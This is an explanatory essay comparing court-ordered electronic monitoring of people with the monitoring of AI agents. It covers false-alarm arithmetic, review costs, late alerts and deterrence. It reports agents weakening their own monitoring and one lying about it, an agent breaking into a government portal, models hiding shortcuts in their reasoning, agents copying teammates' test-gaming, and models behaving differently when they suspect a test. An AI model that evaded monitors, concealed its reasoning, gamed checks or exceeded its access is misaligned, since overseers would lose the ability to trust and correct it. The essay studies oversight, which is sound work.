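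Reassuring percentages also need careful reading. In the Cook County review, fewer than 1% of monitored defendants in a sample from 2016 to 2018 were facing a new arrest for violence, and 88% of people in the sheriff's programme never went absent without leave. The Coalition says that 94% of people released since the Pretrial Fairness Act took effect have faced no new charge for a violent crime or a crime against a person while awaiting trial. The other 6% could still be a large number of people, and the figure can't show whether monitoring works because it covers everyone released, with or without a monitor.

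### A hundred bad sessions in ten million

AI monitors face a harder version of the false-alarm problem, because serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer among agents than curfew violations are among people. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, and 100 of them go seriously wrong. Its AI monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones:

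95 ÷ 10,095 = 0.9%

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor is very accurate. In the sheriff's programme, about 80% of alerts were false.

This is the base-rate problem. When almost every session is harmless, even a tiny error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only five true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 1,000 false alerts and making nearly 9% of all alerts real.

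A second filter can do this. Suppose it examines each flagged session more thoroughly, keeps 90% of the true alerts and passes only 2% of the false ones. If a human then spends 15 minutes on each remaining alert, the results are:

| | Monitor alone | With a second filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts | 95 | 86 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 30% |
| Bad sessions missed | 5 | 14 |
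| Human review time | About 2,500 hours | About 72 hours |

If reviewers have time for only 1,000 alerts, the filter can help them find more bad sessions, even though it nearly triples the number that the system misses. Without the filter, they would have to pick 1,000 of the 10,095 alerts and would find about nine bad sessions. With it, they can read every remaining alert and could find all 86 bad sessions among them.

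These gains depend on the second filter making different mistakes from the first. If the monitor flags a harmless command because it misinterprets the command, a second model that misinterprets it the same way will flag it too. Anthropic's two-stage check for Claude Code had the same trade-off, with fewer false blocks but more misses.

OpenAI's internal monitor raised a moderate-severity alert in at most one session in 20,000, whereas the monitor in the example flags about one in 1,000. OpenAI's reviewers therefore have far fewer alerts to check, but the alert count doesn't show whether OpenAI's monitor makes few mistakes or just has a high threshold.

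### Can companies afford to monitor every agent?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are deploying agents faster than they are building the capacity to monitor them. In their example, a bank signing up new clients uses agents to verify identities, collect credit histories and check compliance. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much. Even if the bank paid, it would not have the full record, because different companies hold different parts and don't share them.

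Checking the records also costs money. Anthropic found that its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations in real time, could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Then someone has to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure from cybersecurity, where analysts get thousands of alerts a day and 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. A bank's reviewer would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

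The burnout figure is a reason to worry about the job, but it doesn't measure how many real alerts people miss, and it comes from security staff rather than people who review AI agents. Anthropic's test of human approval raises the same concern, though, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts.

Anthropic has already cut the extra computing needed for automated checking from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on every request and a full check only on suspicious ones. For example, if the light check added 0.5% to the computing for every request, and the full check added 23% but ran on only 2% of them, the total would be 0.5% + (0.02 × 23%), or just under 1%. This solves much of the computing problem, but qualified reviewers are still in short supply.

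Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents closely and others lightly. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. They also want a shared format for agent records, with built-in privacy protections. They point out that cybersecurity teams control costs by sampling, for instance by recording one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic.

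Sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a company examined a random 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million sessions, it would have only about a 10% chance of catching any of the 100 bad ones. That might be acceptable for the meeting summaries, but not for an agent that could ruin somebody with a single mistake.

They also answer the objection that companies should rely on sandboxes instead. They argue that a company has to predict failures to constrain them, while monitoring is meant for failures it can't predict. This is only partly right, because a sandbox with no internet connection prevents every misuse of the internet, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the sandbox works. Monitoring also requires some idea of what suspicious behaviour looks like. The stronger argument for monitoring is that sandboxes have unknown weaknesses, as OpenAI discovered in the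 Hugging Face breach.

### Alerts that came late or not at all

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

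If a monitor stops working, the lack of alerts can look like good behaviour. Cook County's court deals with this by treating a device that stops communicating as a sign that the monitored person may be absent. A developer can likewise investigate missing records, provided the agent cannot access the system that detects them.

The breach of an Australian Medicare website shows how long the chain can take when the developer's monitoring doesn't catch an act as it happens. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

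| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. About four weeks later, it emailed the Australian government at an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

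Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the timeline does. The government's own security agencies also failed to detect the breach, and an inquiry will look into why.

The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The late warning still let officials close the portal and move the data to more secure systems. But the vulnerability remained for almost three months after OpenAI's agent found it, and someone with worse intentions could have used it in that time.

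Even a fast response can come too late. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. That is much shorter than 83 days, but it's long enough for someone to copy a database.

### When to block an action beforehand

Blocking an action until something has checked it avoids the race between the alert and the harm. But it also delays harmless work and sometimes stops it by mistake. The check is worth its cost if

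*h* × *L* × (*b* − *a*) > *c*

where *h* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *b* is the share of that loss that a check beforehand would prevent, *a* is the share that a later alert would prevent, and *c* is the average cost of checking an action, including delays and mistaken blocks.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per action. Checking each action beforehand costs $1 and would prevent 90% of that loss. If the agent is editing files that have good backups, an alert after the action might prevent 85% of the loss, so checking first saves only another 5%, or 25 cents, and isn't worth $1. If the agent is permanently deleting the only copy of a file, a later alert prevents none of the loss, so checking first saves $4.50 and is well worth $1.

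An alert also has to arrive while the harm can still be reversed. An engineer might be able to reverse a bank transfer within an hour, but not after the recipient has moved the money on. With asynchronous monitoring like OpenAI's, the alert may come too late for that. If the harm becomes permanent in five minutes, an alert after 30 minutes is too late to reverse it.

The calculation changes when an action affects outsiders, because the company doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose that in the deletion example, customers suffer 90% of the damage. The $1 check still prevents $4.50 of expected loss per action, but only 45 cents of that would have fallen on the company, so a company that considers only its own costs would skip the check. This is a reason for customers or regulators to require checks on such actions.

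Checking these actions first needn't slow down everything an agent does. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, although fast actions and those that affect outsiders would also need checking. The company could let the agent read files and edit backed-up copies freely, but require approval before it deletes the originals or sends them to someone else.

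## Do the reasons monitoring works on people apply to AI agents?

Some of them do, but probably not the most important one. People on monitors may reoffend less than former prisoners because they avoid the damage that prison does, fear getting caught, or spend less time with other offenders. The first reason has the best evidence behind it, but it has no clear counterpart in AI, since nobody has shown that a sandbox makes a model worse.

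### The harm prison does

In the hypothetical county at the start, police rearrested 30 of every 100 people after prison, 20 of every 100 on monitors and 15 of every 100 who went free. Call these rates *P*, *M* and *F*, and suppose all three describe the same kind of people. The advantage of monitoring over prison then has two parts:

*P* − *M* = (*P* − *F*) + (*F* − *M*)

30 − 20 = (30 − 15) + (15 − 20) = 15 − 5

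Prison adds 15 rearrests compared with freedom, and the monitor adds five. Monitoring therefore leads to ten fewer rearrests than prison, even though the monitor itself prevents none. A study that measures only this difference can't separate the effect of avoiding prison from the effect of the monitor.

The best evidence on how prison causes harm comes from Sweden. Grenet and colleagues found that monitored people got more work, and also tested whether prison teaches people to commit crimes. They separated crimes that take some skill, such as theft and drug dealing, from more spontaneous ones, such as assault and drunk driving. If prisoners mainly learned from each other, keeping people out of prison should have reduced the skilled crimes most. Instead, the spontaneous crimes fell significantly, while the skilled ones showed no clear change. The difference in work is therefore the most likely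 explanation, at least for people with sentences of three months or less, many of them drunk drivers. Prison might teach more to a car thief who spends three years among other car thieves.

Time in a sandbox has no comparable effect on a model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Running the model doesn't change them, even for a month in a sandbox. The model may have kept notes from earlier sessions, but the developer can delete those. So if *P* and *F* stand for the harm an agent does later, with and without a period in a sandbox, the difference between them is probably close to zero. That leaves only the effect of the monitor itself, and the studies of prison provide little evidence about that.

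The closest AI parallel to a prison that makes inmates worse comes from training. A reward hack is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises research on whether models that learn to do this also get worse in other ways. In an Anthropic experiment, such models attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors in unrelated tests. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, which consistently learned to reward hack but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Even if the effect is real, it is caused by the flawed tasks and not by confinement, so a model trained on the same tasks with full internet access would presumably develop the same behaviour.

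### What a sandbox costs

A defender of monitoring can reply that sandboxes do a different kind of harm. A confined agent that finds an error in a live database has to wait for somebody with access to fix it. Confinement also hides how the agent would behave in real use, so the developer may discover the agent's faults only after removing the sandbox.

OpenAI has some evidence for the second point. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was getting more upset, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. The conversations flagged this way were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Some of the problems would have been hard to anticipate. For example, one user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which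 could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without checking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing everything.

Rare mistakes like this are easy to miss in a test. Suppose an agent makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 20,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has a 61% chance of missing it, even if the test sessions are like real ones. A million real sessions would contain about 50 examples.

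The Excel case also shows that learning this way can do harm, because the failure came to light only after the user had lost the data. Sheahan studied conversations, not agents with access to live systems. A developer could learn a good deal by giving a confined agent copies of real tasks and comparing its proposals with what engineers did. That wouldn't reveal everything, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The reply is therefore a good argument for some real use, but a much weaker one for giving an agent permission to delete things.

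### What counts as a punishment for a model?

In the standard economic theory of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, people break a rule when the gain is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The evidence that monitoring works this way on people is mixed. The bracelets in Buenos Aires may have worked by deterring people or only by keeping them out of a violent prison, and later trials mostly failed to repeat the early success of Hawaii's swift penalties.

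It is hard to say what an agent would lose by being punished. If a developer stops one session, thousands of others may be running the same model with no record of what happened. Retraining is more like a treatment than a threat because it changes how the model behaves, and a court that could change a burglar's behavior that way wouldn't need to deter him.

Agents do react to information about penalties, however. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier of toner for a simulated company. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. In some versions the instructions also mentioned a fine:

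| Fine | Chance of an audit, as described to the agent | Chance of a fine at which breaking the rule stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule every time when it was a firm command with no mention of a fine. Adding the smallest fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the largest fine restored it to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. But five of the twelve models obeyed the command every time even with the smallest fine. Each model attempted each version only about 25 times, so the percentages are rough.

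News of someone else's punishment made some models comply much more often. With a softer version of the rule and the smallest fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% when it was also told that another company had been fined. Under the same rule and fine, telling the agents about a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less, unless the instructions also stressed obeying the law.

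This resembles deterrence, except that the company would pay the fine, not the model. The agents were weighing their employer's costs, as a purchasing manager might, so the experiment can't show that a model would behave better to avoid its own retraining. It does show that a developer shouldn't assume that warning an agent about penalties will help, because a small penalty can make the rule look optional.

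### A penalty that hid the problem

Reinforcement learning is the closest thing to punishing a model. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

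Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the same run, the features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with that rise, 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have gone from 11 to 46. A manager who judged only by the written reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

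The run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it. But in a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the penalised model mostly learned not to write about them. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

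OpenAI made a related mistake, with no clear damage. In some of the training for recent models, the AI graders that scored the model's work could also read its written reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's report of what followed, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. (CoT is chain of thought, another name for written reasoning, and RL is reinforcement learning.)

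OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that its models were still easy to monitor. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error, and the measure didn't change.

The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models. But an average score can miss a rare, important change. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the graders penalized only those mentions, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in every million. That is too few to change the overall measure noticeably, but the model might still learn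 to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

These results don't contradict Google's. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly, so a model that wrote about a shortcut was more likely to be penalized. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but there is little sign that it affected their scores. The error also seems easy to make, since the review reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

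A developer that lowers a model's training score when its reasoning is flagged may therefore get fewer flags without better behaviour. Criminal courts don't have quite this problem, because a GPS device records where someone went even if they lie about it.

It is uncertain how easily a model could hide its reasoning. OpenAI found that current reasoning models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, but doesn't know why or whether that will last. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much more control than other models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

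### Behaving well because someone might be checking

Deterrence also depends on what people believe. Someone who thinks their ankle monitor is broken has less reason to keep their curfew. OpenAI reported a similar possibility for models in March 2026. During the part of training meant to improve its abilities, o3 wrote more and more about how someone might grade or check its work. In tests of whether it would behave as its developers intended, it wrote that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2% earlier in that training.

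Reasoning like this does no harm in itself, and a model that expects checks may behave well because of them. But if checks are its only reason to behave well, it may behave badly wherever it thinks nobody is checking. OpenAI gives the example of a customer with strict privacy terms, where a model might conclude that its actions are probably not logged. The model could also be wrong about this and misbehave while being monitored.

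There is little sign of this in ordinary use so far. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations, and none of those showed that the model knew where it was running. But low figures are hard to interpret. In one test, where a model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to act well for better reasons, or it may only have stopped writing about oversight, and OpenAI can't yet tell which.

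### How cheating spreads between agents

Evidence from Sweden only weakly supports the idea that prisons spread crime, but agents clearly pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions required agents to report such problems and forbade them to write code just to pass the test.

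When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. An automatic check labelled work "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, agents saw an example of a cheat that had been accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater cut cheating from 96% to 68%. So the agents responded to a sanction against somebody else, but most of them still cheated. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, and they still know that method after the cheat is rejected.

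An AI reviewer didn't solve the problem either. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected. The reviewer would probably have rejected their cheats too, which is enough if review happens before an action takes effect. But with asynchronous monitoring, an agent could copy a harmful action and complete it before anyone rejected it.

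Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. There were no labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because seeing honest neighbours fail the faulty test could also have raised cheating across a neighbourhood. In another experiment, agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, and never after seeing an empty record. The experiments that changed a single label are better evidence of cause and effect.

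Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two warnings. If the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the same conversation moved on to another problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of this difference disappeared. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. An agent that has learned to cheat from its teammates is therefore easier to reform than a person, because a new session removes most of that influence.

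Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is hard to know how quickly other kinds of misconduct would spread.

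Peer influence is a reason to monitor people rather than imprison them, because prison puts offenders together and a monitor lets them stay at home. It may instead be a reason to confine AI agents, because a sandbox for a single agent cuts it off from other agents' mistakes, while an agent with wide access may read shared code, messages and notes all day. Sandboxes lose this advantage if the agents in them can exchange messages, as agents did before the Hugging Face breach. The useful precaution is to control what agents can copy from each other, whether or not they are confined.

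### Copies, speed and records

People on ankle monitors mostly offend independently of each other, but copies of a model can all fail in the same way at once. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of committing a serious crime, the expected number of crimes is 10, and the actual number will usually be between 4 and 17. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a model that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and the flaw makes every copy cause a serious incident on the same day. The expected number of incidents is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. A long record of good behaviour is less reassuring for the agents than for the people, although one correction can repair every copy.

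Agents also work faster than people can review them. One that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions in the half hour that OpenAI allows for its monitor to review a finished session. OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring, which is more worrying than delay.

A monitor may also share the agent's faults. Suppose a monitor normally misses 5% of bad sessions, or five in every 100. If 20 of those 100 come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, and it misses 80% of them, it misses 16 of those 20 and four of the other 80, for a total of 20. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But it only had to recognise a plain breach of a written rule, which is easier than noticing a mistake in its own assumptions.

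Two differences favour monitoring agents. The first is that their records can be more detailed. An ankle monitor shows that someone was in a shop at 3 p.m., but not whether they paid. An agent's log can contain every command, its result and the reasoning before it. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, 96% of the violations came with some mention of the rule the agent was breaking, so a reviewer would have had something to find. However, the models that broke the rule least weren't always the most likely to mention it when they did. Mistral Small broke the rule less than most but had the highest share of violations with no mention of it, at 7.4%.

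Logs may also become less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique to work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, a monitor will have less to read, although it can still check the commands.

The other advantage is that a developer can immediately withdraw access from every copy of an agent by cancelling its login, whereas a court may have to wait for the police to find someone. This works only if someone has noticed the problem and the agent hasn't obtained another login.

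### Which findings carry over

| Finding about people | Does it carry over to agents? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reoffend less after monitoring than after prison | No | Nobody has shown that a sandbox makes a model worse |
| People on monitors can do harm that custody would prevent | Yes | An agent with live access can damage things a working sandbox would put out of reach |
| Better detection can raise recorded violations even if behaviour improves | Yes | The same arithmetic applies to an incident log |
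| The risk of getting caught may improve behaviour | In part | Agents respond to information about checks and fines, but a penalty in training can teach a model to hide what it does |
| Offenders may learn crime from each other in prison | In part | Agents copy each other's cheating, but through shared work, which confinement can reduce |
| Monitoring brings more people under supervision | In part | The equivalent is giving more agents wide access, and the evidence of a causal link comes from only two developers |
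| Closer supervision sends people back to custody for minor violations | In part | More monitoring produces more alerts, but stopping a session is cheap and the developer may prefer to ignore them |
| Alerts often come too late or lead to no action | Yes | Serious misbehaviour is rarer among so many sessions, and agents act faster |

The "no" in the first row could change if developers train new models on the records they increasingly have of agents at work. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on records of six months of sandboxed work and another on records of six months of monitored work in live systems, then give both the same tests. If the sandboxed copy cheated more or handled real customers' files less carefully, confinement would be doing lasting damage, and the evidence from prisons would become much more relevant.
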